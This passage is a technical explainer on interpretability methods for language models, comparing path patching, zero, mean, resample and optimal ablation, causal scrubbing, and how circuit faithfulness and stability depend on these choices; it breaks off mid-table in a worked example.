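The researchers speculate that these two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise can remove this information, but substituting another number preserves it, so the heads then have little effect on whether the model continues with a number. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count excluding such heads as an advantage, because they wanted to know how the particular number influences the answer.

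Single-token corruption is the right control for studying how the model handles differences between numbers. Keeping only the paths through heads 8.8 and 9.1 recovered 72.8 per cent of the effect, and keeping those through eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0 per cent. But the 98 per cent covers only those differences, not how the model recognises that a number belongs in that position.

### Paths that interact or cancel

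Even with a fixed pair of prompts, a path's effect size can depend on which other paths are corrupted. In the worked example with x_c = 0, corrupting the path through f0 and f1 lowers the output by 8 if all other paths are clean, but by only 4 if the path from x through f1 is already corrupted. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues call these conditions contexts in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026). Each of the other paths can be clean or corrupted, so a path in a network with k paths has 2^(k−1) contexts.

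Corrupting the four paths of the example one at a time, starting from the clean run, gives effects of 8, 5, 2 and 1. These add up to 16, but corrupting all four together lowers the output by only 12. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this double counting by taking a weighted average of each path's effect over contexts. Here it gives 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 12. Liu and colleagues propose Path Contribution, which adds up the path's gradient at points between the corrupted and the clean input. Its values also sum to the total, and in this example they are the same as the Shapley values.

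Looking at separate paths can also reveal effects that cancel. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and found a neuron that was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the answer "3". The 16,384 paths from this neuron to that answer had strong positive and negative effects that nearly offset each other, so the neuron's small net effect was misleading. Liu and colleagues tested image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, so their results don't show how often this happens in language models.

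If one path adds a piece of information and another removes it, corrupting either alone will change the output, but corrupting both may not. Whether these cancelling paths count as important therefore depends on how the researcher groups them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept a hypothesis that excludes both, because together they have no effect on the prompts studied, though they might not cancel on other prompts.

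Path patching also makes the model's internal state less natural in one respect. In an ordinary run, f1 and the output receive the same value of f0. Corrupting only one path gives them different values, which no input could do. Path patching locates an effect more precisely than ordinary patching, but this mismatch makes it rely more heavily on the model behaving normally when activations from two prompts mix.

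### The cost of following every path

Testing each head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patches. The model has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and 28,512 connections between heads if queries, keys and values count separately. It has far more complete paths. In each of the 12 layers, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes (13 × 2)^12, or about 10^17 paths, even without distinguishing token positions.

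A researcher with a specific hypothesis can avoid most of this work, because all the unimportant paths share one counterfactual input and the software can reuse the results. Searching for the right hypothesis is much harder. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes evaluating circuits by complete paths as often intractable and leaves it out of the experiments.

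Most automatic searches test edges, the connections between components. Barez and colleagues describe one such method, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which starts at the output and patches each edge in turn. It removes an edge if the effect is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise it keeps the edge and tests those leading into the component where that edge starts.

An edge is a coarser unit than a path, because many paths can share one edge. In the worked example, the edge from A to f1 is part of both the path that starts with f0 and the one that skips it. With x_c = 0, corrupting the edge lowers the output to 3, while corrupting only the path through f0 lowers it to 4. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes Isolating Path Effects, a method by Brunello and colleagues that changes the signal along one complete path without changing the signal along other paths that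 share its edges.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Gradients.** *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) estimates the effects of all edges together by multiplying the change in each sender by the gradient at the receiver. The simplest version is often inaccurate, so the study computes gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.
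- **Removing heads first.** Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, discard heads that seem irrelevant before path patching begins. This shrank the search by 56 per cent on average and saved between 60 and 93 per cent of the computing cost, while the resulting circuits overlapped substantially with those from the full search.
- **Searching for the strongest paths.** Liu and colleagues compute an upper limit for each group of paths and explore the most promising group first. They applied this to a 12-layer network with about 10^28 paths on a laptop, although that network was far simpler than a language model.

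Andersen and colleagues use a shortcut that discards heads based on two scores. One depends on the difference between clean and corrupted activations, where the corruptions include single-token edits such as replacing S2 with "Alex". Used alone, this score could discard heads that respond equally to both prompts, which patching with the corrupted prompt can also miss. To reduce that risk, they also keep heads that rank highly on the other score, which uses only the clean prompt.

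### Combining path patching with targeted corruptions

Recent studies of larger models still rely on narrow edits. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) changes only the direction of the last rotation in a description, partly because angles can differ in token count. It then measures every head's direct effect on the output and finds that the key heads are in the middle and upper layers. This is partly to be expected, since measuring direct effects misses early heads that act through later ones.

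*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) isolates a path through selected layers at the entity's position. The first selected layer receives the clean embedding, and each later one receives the output of the selected layer before it. The layers in between receive activations from a prompt about another entity. If the model still gives the original answer, the selected layers are sufficient without the others' normal contribution.

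A more detailed combination comes from *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026), which studied four models with up to about 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models received facts and rules labelled with letters and had to write out a chain of deductions in the style of worked examples. The researchers corrupted a different part of the prompt for each kind of decision.

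| What the corruption changes | Decision under study |
|---|---|
| One fact | Which premise to use |
| The conditions of two rules | Whether to add another premise |
| The condition of one rule | Which rule to apply |
| The search strategy in the worked examples | Which premise to use, given the strategy |

The first step used denoising to find important heads. Patching at the edited positions located heads that read the information, and patching just before the model's decision located heads that use it. The heads that read the information were mostly in earlier layers than the heads that use it. In Llama, patching a single head changed the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

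The researchers then used path patching to measure how the heads affect one another. They corrupted a sender head, recorded how a later head responded, and copied only that response into a new clean run. In Llama, for example, heads 11.12 and 12.3 passed information about rule conditions to head 19.12. The researchers needed several corruptions to identify what kind of information each connection carries, because a single contrast could not show this.

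However, the procedure they describe, unlike that of Wang and colleagues, does not hold the heads between sender and receiver at their clean values. The signal from layer 11 to layer 19 could therefore pass through other heads. The results support the claim that one head influences another, but not that the connection is direct.

Three of the corruptions change letters in the facts or rules, and heads 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12 appear among the reading heads for all three. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that each of these heads performs several reasoning tasks, but a head that only passes letters forward might produce the same result.

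As a separate check, they set the output of the selected heads to zero. Disabling about 3 per cent of all heads in this way reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps on their own problems to almost zero, while disabling the same share at random reduced it much less. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it doesn't test the routes between them. Disabling the selected heads also reduced performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than disabling random heads did, so they are probably not used only for deduction.

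## Averaged, resampled and optimised baselines

Path patching shows which route an effect takes, but the result still depends on the corrupted input. In the worked example above, patching with the input −2 missed a path that patching with 0 detected. Researchers can address this by using many corrupted prompts instead of one. They can average a component's activation over the set, draw replacement activations from it at random, or search for the constant that harms the model's performance least.

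### A formula for each baseline

As before, M_e(x) is the activation of component e on prompt x, and Y(x, m) is the output measure on x when that activation is fixed at m. Let z be a prompt drawn from a set D, let E denote the average over such draws, and let x' and z' be the corrupted versions of x and z.

| Baseline | Output after the replacement |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Y(x, 0) |
| One corrupted prompt | Y(x, M_e(x')) |
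| Mean ablation | Y(x, E[M_e(z)]) |
| Counterfactual mean ablation | Y(x, E[M_e(z')]) |
| Resample ablation | E[Y(x, M_e(z))] |
| Optimal ablation | Y(x, a*) |

Subtracting the normal output, Y(x, M_e(x)), from the output with the component replaced gives the component's score. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed the last of these methods, which fixes the component at a constant a*. This constant is the value of a that minimises E[L(z, a)], where L(z, a) measures how far the model's output on z moves from normal when the component is fixed at a.

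Mean ablation averages a set of activations and then runs the rest of the model once, while resample ablation runs the rest of the model on each of those activations and then averages the outputs. The two methods give the same result if the later computation is linear, but their results can differ a great deal otherwise.

### A component with two values

Suppose a component takes the values −1 and +1 equally often and is +1 on the current prompt. The table shows the effect of each replacement when the output equals the component's value and when it equals the square of that value. The normal output is 1 in both cases.

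| Baseline | Replacement value | Effect if output = component | Effect if output = square |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrupted prompt | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another corrupted prompt | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Resample | +1 or −1 | −1 on average | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Optimal, for squared error | 0 for the component, ±1 for its square | −1 | 0 |

When the output equals the component, a single corrupted prompt gives either no effect or twice the average effect, depending on which prompt the researcher chooses. The mean and resampled baselines both give the average effect, −1.

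Suppose a component is +1 or −1 equally often on real prompts, and the output is its square. The output is then always 1, so the component's sign makes no difference, and resampling gives the correct effect of 0. Mean ablation gives an effect of −1 because it sets the component to its average, 0, a value that never occurs on real prompts.

Zero ablation and mean ablation give the same result here only because the component's mean is zero. If its values were instead 9 and 11, with 11 on the current prompt, and the output equalled the component's value, mean ablation would change the output by −1 and zero ablation by −11. Most of the second change comes from removing the constant 10, which is unrelated to how the component distinguishes one prompt from another.

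An average effect can also hide large effects in opposite directions. If the output equals a component that is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, mean ablation lowers the output by 1 on the first half and raises it by 1 on the second. The average effect is zero even though the component determines the output completely. The logit difference avoids this if the researcher always subtracts the wrong answer's logit from the right answer's. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually take the absolute change for each pair of inputs before averaging, but they also describe a case where cancellation is useful. If half the prompts ask which of two animals is bigger and half ask which is smaller, a general preference for common animal names helps on one half and hurts on the other. Averaging before taking the absolute value removes this preference from the result.

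### The choice of prompts to average over

Averaging or resampling activations over a set of prompts removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. A component whose activation is constant across the set therefore scores zero, just as it would under single-token corruption if its activation were the same on both prompts. The result still depends on the researcher's choice of prompts, though the choice is now of a set instead of a single contrast.

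When Wang and colleagues tested their indirect object circuit, they replaced the activation of each head outside the circuit with that head's average over ABC prompts, which contain three unrelated names. They rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Zero ablation also gave noisy results.

They averaged separately within each sentence template because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. The next table shows how other sets would have changed the test.

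| Set of prompts | What the average keeps | What the average removes |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object prompts from one template | The grammar; the fact that a name occurs twice | Which names occur |
| ABC prompts from one template | The grammar; the fact that the prompt contains names | Which names occur; the fact that one occurs twice |
| ABC prompts from all templates | Whatever the templates share | The above, and the grammatical role of each position |
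| One prompt with many different third names at S2 | The first two names and the rest of the sentence | The name at S2 and its repetition |

The last row averages over many single-token corruptions. This protects against an unlucky choice of name, but the average still contains everything the edits leave fixed.

This method also replaces the information it removes with other information. No name occurs twice in any ABC prompt, so if a head signals repetition, its average output over these prompts will signal that no name is repeated. This may affect later components differently from having no signal at all.

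### Re-testing the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method. They used the same measure:

Logit difference recovered = 100 × circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
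|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) instead of whole heads (nodes) | Substantially higher |
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of averaging them | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions at which the circuit places each head | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when the other name comes first |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

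Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100 per cent. This counts against the circuit, because its output favours the right name more strongly than the full model's does. Other combinations of choices gave scores below zero. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have reduced Wang and colleagues' confidence in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

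The difference between averaging and resampling was statistically significant for ablations of whole heads (p = 0.00001), but not for ablations of connections. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts averaged. Wang and colleagues had used only about seven prompts per template.

These two results are probably related. The average of a single prompt is just a resample, so resampling and averaging over a large set are two ends of one scale. Suppose an activation has variance σ² and the output is linear in it. Replacing the activation with the average of n random draws gives an expected squared error of

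Error = σ² × (1 + 1/n)

The squared error is 2σ² for one draw, about 1.14σ² for seven and 1.01σ² for a hundred. Resampling therefore gives twice the squared error of using the true mean, even in a linear model. The average logit difference, however, would be the same for any number of draws in a linear model, because random errors in either direction would cancel. The rise that Miller and colleagues found suggests that the later computation is nonlinear, as in the example with the square.

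The result also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100 per cent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. A prompt on which the full model has almost no preference can produce a very large percentage, and Miller and colleagues found a few outliers in the tens of thousands. They conclude that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts.

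They found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. One came from a study in which Pythia-2.8B predicts whether a named athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was roughly 33 per cent, as expected from guessing. With resampling it was 0 per cent, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so favoured a wrong answer. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the athlete's sport, not to describe a full circuit, so the low score doesn't refute it.

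A tiny transformer with a known algorithm shows why no single baseline gives the correct circuit. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries token positions. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling preserves this information and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection looks essential.

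Earlier researchers tested three automatic search methods on this model and found that none fully recovered the correct circuit. But they defined the correct circuit by zero ablation and searched for it with resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the baseline is part of the task's definition. For the indirect object prompts, they suggest zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name as the next word, and mean ablation to study how the model chooses the name given that context.

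The choice between zero and mean ablation can make a large practical difference. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) permanently removed parts of GPT-2 small that had little effect on predicting the third letter of an acronym, such as the "O" in "CEO". With zero ablation, the model could shrink by only about 20 per cent before accuracy collapsed, whereas with mean ablation it could shrink by 33 per cent and keep 100 per cent accuracy, using all the MLP layers but only two attention heads.

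Removing a head meant replacing its output with a constant, its average output, so the result doesn't show that the removed heads contribute nothing. Over five runs, the reduced models contained on average only 20 per cent of the eight heads in a published circuit for the same task. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that a constant can stand in for some of the missing heads. For example, every prompt calls for a letter, so a constant could replace a head that merely promotes letters.

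### Choosing the constant by optimisation

Li and Janson instead ask how well the model could do the task without any information from the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can cause harm. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

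Their example is a classifier that depends on one component to choose between two equally likely labels. If the model responds sensibly to losing that component's information, it gives each label a probability of 0.5. The cross-entropy loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, which measures the value of the missing information. If the component's replacement value comes from an input with the other label, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0, so the loss is infinite and no longer measures that value.

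Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by using the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No method whose replacement is independent of the current prompt can give a lower expected loss. The expected loss from resampling is an average of the losses from many fixed values, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Zero and the mean are also fixed values, so they cannot do better than the best one. The mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, but in a nonlinear model it can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

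This proof does not cover paired corrupted prompts, because they depend on the current prompt. If the two prompts share a template, the replacement can still carry useful information about that template.

Li and Janson compared six baselines on the indirect object task, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. They measured the loss as the KL divergence from the model's normal output. They made the paired corrupted prompt by replacing the names with random distinct ones.

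| Baseline | Mean loss per component | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this loss (median) | Rank correlation with paired prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired corrupted prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, most of the loss under zero, mean or resample ablation could therefore be avoided without giving the model any information about the prompt. Li and Janson attribute this excess to spoofing. Ablation with the paired prompt comes much closer to the optimum, which supports the usual practice of changing only a few tokens. But its mean loss is still more than eight times that of optimal ablation, so the two methods must give very different losses for a few components.

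The comparison is less favourable to means and resamples than it could be. Li and Janson averaged by token position across all templates, while Wang and colleagues averaged within each template. Li and Janson's resamples could also come from a sentence with a different structure. Some of the excess loss therefore reflects mismatched grammar, which averaging and resampling within a template would avoid. Li and Janson note that resampling causes much less harm on the greater-than task, where all prompts share one template.

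They then searched for circuits that worked well with each baseline. At 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, the best indirect object circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32 per cent lower than under paired prompts, 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resampling.

The circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand also came closer to optimal under optimal ablation than under the other baselines. On the indirect object task, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 per cent lower than the published one, and on the greater-than task 42 per cent lower. With the other baselines, optimised circuits with fewer connections had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower on the first task and 70 to 84 per cent lower on the second. Li and Janson argue that the published circuits probably contain the important components, so a baseline under which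 they are nearly optimal is more trustworthy. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because constants fitted to a circuit may also compensate for parts it lacks.

### Objections to an optimised constant

An optimised constant may be a value that the component never takes. In the two-valued example, the best constant for the linear output is 0, which never occurs. Li and Janson reply that naturalness is the wrong standard for internal components. The other neurons in a layer usually almost determine any one neuron's value, so nearly any replacement creates an unnatural combination. They instead judge a replacement by whether it passes misleading information to later computation.

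More seriously, optimisation may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. However, on the task used in this comparison, GPT-2 small has backup name movers, heads that largely take over only when others fail. A low loss under optimal ablation shows that the remaining components can do the task with help from a well-chosen constant, but not that they do it this way in a normal run.

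Nor does optimal ablation remove all spoofing. If every possible value of a component conveys definite information, no constant can represent its absence.

A constant's main advantage is that it works when no comparable prompt exists. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so copying activations between matching positions mixes unrelated words. Reversing the order of two driving directions or misspelling a word causes the same problem. In their circuit experiments, they used one constant per component at all positions after the start of the prompt, so no alignment was needed.

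Li and Janson also used an optimised constant in place of Gaussian noise in causal tracing. For groups of five attention layers at the last token of a factual prompt, restoring the clean outputs recovered at most 20.2 per cent of the lost probability with noise and at most 42.6 per cent with the constant. In the middle layers, where they suspect the model does little of the factual recall, the average recovery was 7.0 per cent with noise and 1.7 per cent with the constant. They describe this as more precise localisation. But they trained the constant to make the restoration as successful as possible, so higher peaks are partly expected, and the lower values in the middle layers are stronger evidence.

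### Causal scrubbing

The methods so far test only whether a component matters. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses resampling to test hypotheses about what a component computes. The researcher states which features of the input each component responds to, then replaces each component's activation with one from another input that has the same features. If the hypothesis is correct, the model's behaviour should stay the same.

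Suppose the hypothesis is that a component only detects whether a number is even. The researcher can then replace the component's activation on 4 with its activation on 10. Under the hypothesis, components outside the proposed circuit don't matter, so their replacements can come from any input in the set. Each path through the model gets its own copy of the shared components, as in the general form of path patching.

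The method resamples instead of averaging because averaging can make a correct hypothesis fail. Suppose a component takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, the output is its square, and the hypothesis is that only the value's magnitude matters. If the current value is 2, the permitted replacements are 2 and −2. Both give the normal output of 4, so the hypothesis passes. Replacing the value with their average, 0, would change the output to 0 and wrongly refute the hypothesis.

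Causal scrubbing does the opposite of single-token corruption. It keeps only the features specified in the hypothesis fixed, varies everything else and checks that this has no effect. It is therefore a much stricter test of whether an explanation is complete, though it still cannot reveal a dependence on something that all the inputs share.

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to refine an account of how a small language model continues repeated patterns, and to study a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Causal scrubbing is a strict test, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which examines models trained with few nonzero weights, uses mean ablation as a weaker substitute. Mean ablation replaces one of the two parts of causal scrubbing. In early results, that part alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

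The study acknowledges objections from earlier work that mean ablation can put the model in an unnatural state, affect its performance unpredictably, and remove variation it depends on. It also claims that mean ablation produces much more complete circuits than activation patching. This is plausible if the average covers varied text, because little stays constant across such text, but an average over a narrow set would not have that advantage.

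### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Mean ablation remains common. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it for all its circuit evaluations, but with a different measure of faithfulness:

Faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4 and the fully ablated model 1, the faithfulness is 3/4, or 75 per cent. Miller and colleagues' measure would give 80 per cent. The baseline affects the first figure twice, through the scores of both the circuit and the fully ablated model.

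*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but calls zero arbitrary, and repeats the experiments with the mean activation over corrupted prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) fixes a set of heads and measures how their effect changes with the replacement, rather than assuming that one circuit is correct for every method.

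The choice of baseline hardly matters when a set of heads has a very clear role. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model sees sums whose answers are all one too high and has to continue the pattern. The researchers disabled the heads that add the extra one by replacing their outputs with zero, with the average over 100 ordinary sums, or with a value specific to each prompt. In every case, accuracy on the altered task fell to 0 per cent and the model gave the ordinary sum 100 per cent of the time.

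Other problems remain whichever baseline is used. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared four replacement values when searching for backup heads in GPT-2 small. The score is again the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

| Replacement | Score when ablating one head at a time |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 |
| Resample | 0.691 |
| Random values with the usual mean and spread | 0.699 |
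| Mean | 0.753 |

Every other baseline worked better than zero, but none worked nearly as well as removing the name movers first, which scored 0.941 to 0.974 across the four replacements.

Zero ablation can also give a high score to the wrong components. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept selected attention heads active and set all others to zero. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the "Near-zero" comparison set kept the most accuracy on several languages, yet disabling it did much less damage than disabling the proposed circuit. The study suggests that the set's high score reflects either redundancy or the removal of other heads that interfere with the task.

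Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores can identify the better of two circuits. They swapped some components of published circuits for others and compared the resulting circuits in pairs of equal size. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts, or a valid answer on the greater-than task. They checked how often the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score, which was based on KL divergence.

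| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the greater-than task, the worse circuit scored higher under zero ablation in more than half of all pairs. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit was on average about 26 percentage points less accurate. But mean ablation is sometimes the less reliable method. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect object circuit with altered versions, the worse circuit scored higher in 33.9 per cent of pairs under mean ablation and 3.9 per cent under zero ablation.

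Resampling has the lowest error rates in the table, but the comparison favours it because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Even with this advantage, resampling ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs of circuits from four automatic search methods.

Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it is robust to the replacements rather than because it reproduces the normal computation. To test this, they selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the model's normal signals, which reversed the wrong preference in 96 of them. Because they selected these cases, the figure doesn't show how often context distortion causes such errors in general.

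## Whether different corruptions find different mechanisms

Finally, a patching claim assumes that the result holds for other pairs of prompts. This assumption often appears to fail, because a new sample of prompts or a different corruption produces a different circuit. The corruptions may expose different parts of the computation, so that each circuit is incomplete. Or the circuits may be interchangeable descriptions of one computation, because several connections in the model can do the same job and each search happens to keep different ones.

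Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections (edges) that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 16, the index is 16/24, or 0.67. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits.

### Why overlap cannot settle the question

The earlier AND and OR networks, in which component A reads the first token and B reads the second, show that the same lack of overlap can have either explanation. In the AND network, a search that corrupts only the first token finds A, and one that corrupts only the second finds B. In the OR network, suppose two searches each corrupt both tokens and remove components for as long as the output stays at 4. The search that removes A first ends with B, and the one that removes B first ends with A.

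| Network | Circuits found | Jaccard index | Faithfulness under own corruption | Faithfulness under the other search's corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, one token corrupted per search | A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR, both tokens corrupted in each search | B and A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows how each circuit performs in a cross-test, under the corruption that produced the other circuit. Each AND circuit is incomplete, while either OR circuit can perform the whole task.

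A failed cross-test can also mean that the model handles different kinds of prompt with separate mechanisms. A researcher can check this by removing each circuit in turn from the full model and running the same clean prompt. Removing either circuit breaks the behaviour if both belong to one mechanism, as in the AND network, but if they are separate mechanisms, removing the one that the prompt doesn't use should have little effect. It therefore matters whether a study changes the corrupted prompts, the clean prompts or both. Most of the evidence on stability comes from changing the clean prompts.

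### Variation between samples of prompts

Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of corrupting each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt in the indirect object and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. If an edge has a mean effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the effects are roughly normally distributed, about a third of prompts will give a value below 0.05 or above 0.15.

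Exact calculation is slow, so most searches use the gradient estimates described earlier. With the simplest version, edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation across prompts is as large as the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. But a search also has to rank thousands of edges and choose a cutoff. When many edges have scores close to the cutoff, small errors can change which ones it keeps.

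To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are random samples with replacement from the original set of prompts. They searched each sample with EAP-IG, the version that computes gradients at several points. These are the mean Jaccard indices between the resulting circuits:

| Model | Indirect object | Greater-than | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
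| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | – | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Only the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small reaches that minimum, and it consisted of a single edge in their comparison of search settings.

The low scores for Llama also need careful interpretation. In the same comparison, the indirect object circuit in Llama-3.2-1B had only seven edges, and the bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of prompts. Differences between circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour show that the search is unreliable, but they are poor evidence that the model has several mechanisms. GPT-2 small provides better evidence, because its indirect object circuits still varied even though their answers differed from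 the full model's on only 11 per cent of prompts.

Averaged over models and tasks, circuit overlap was 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. It would be surprising if rewording prompts changed the circuit less than resampling the same prompts. But the circuits from new datasets and paraphrased prompts were also much more accurate. On the indirect object task, for example, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits had an error of about 0.16 with paraphrased prompts and 0.66 with bootstrap samples. Something besides the wording evidently differed, so these figures do not show that paraphrasing has little effect on the circuit.

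Circuits found under different settings still overlap. Méloux and colleagues generated 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small while varying many settings at once. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30 per cent of the circuits. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5 per cent.

### Changing only the baseline

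Méloux and colleagues also ran searches that differed only in whether the replacement activation came from the corrupted prompt or from an average. The circuit sizes and Jaccard indices they report are enough to work out how many edges the two circuits share in six cases:

| Model and task | Edges with corrupted prompt | Edges with average | Edges in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 20 | 20 | 20 |
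| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 16 | 28 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 25 | 24 | 24 |

In every case, the two circuits are identical or the larger one contains the smaller. Here, using a corrupted prompt rather than an average mostly affected how many edges the search kept.

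The study also reports an overlap of only 0.086 between two greater-than circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but most of that difference comes from how the two searches combined scores. One used averaged activations as its baseline and summed each edge's scores across prompts, while the other used corrupted prompts and took the median. Changing only the baseline gives the 16-edge and 28-edge circuits in the table, which have an overlap of 0.57.

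Averaging separately at each token position had a larger effect. For the same model and task, it produced a 33-edge circuit that shared only 14 edges with the 28-edge one, and error rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The details of a baseline can therefore matter more than its general type.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the strength of Gaussian noise in GPT-2 small, using nine levels from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most variable, relative to its average, at about 0.2. They conclude that the circuit depends on the strength of the corruption, and recommend testing a range of strengths instead of one. Because they compared edges and did not cross-test the circuits, it is unclear whether different strengths engage different mechanisms or only change which of several similar edges are selected.

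### Better estimates and separate templates

Part of the instability comes from the estimator. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify a flaw in EAP-IG and propose a correction called CEAP. Both methods move the input in small steps from the corrupted to the clean prompt, but they combine the steps differently:

EAP-IG score = total change in activation × average gradient

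CEAP score = sum over steps of (change in activation during the step × gradient at that step)

An example from their proof shows why this matters. Two activations, A and B, contribute separately to the output over three steps.

| Step | Change in A | Gradient for A | Change in B | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

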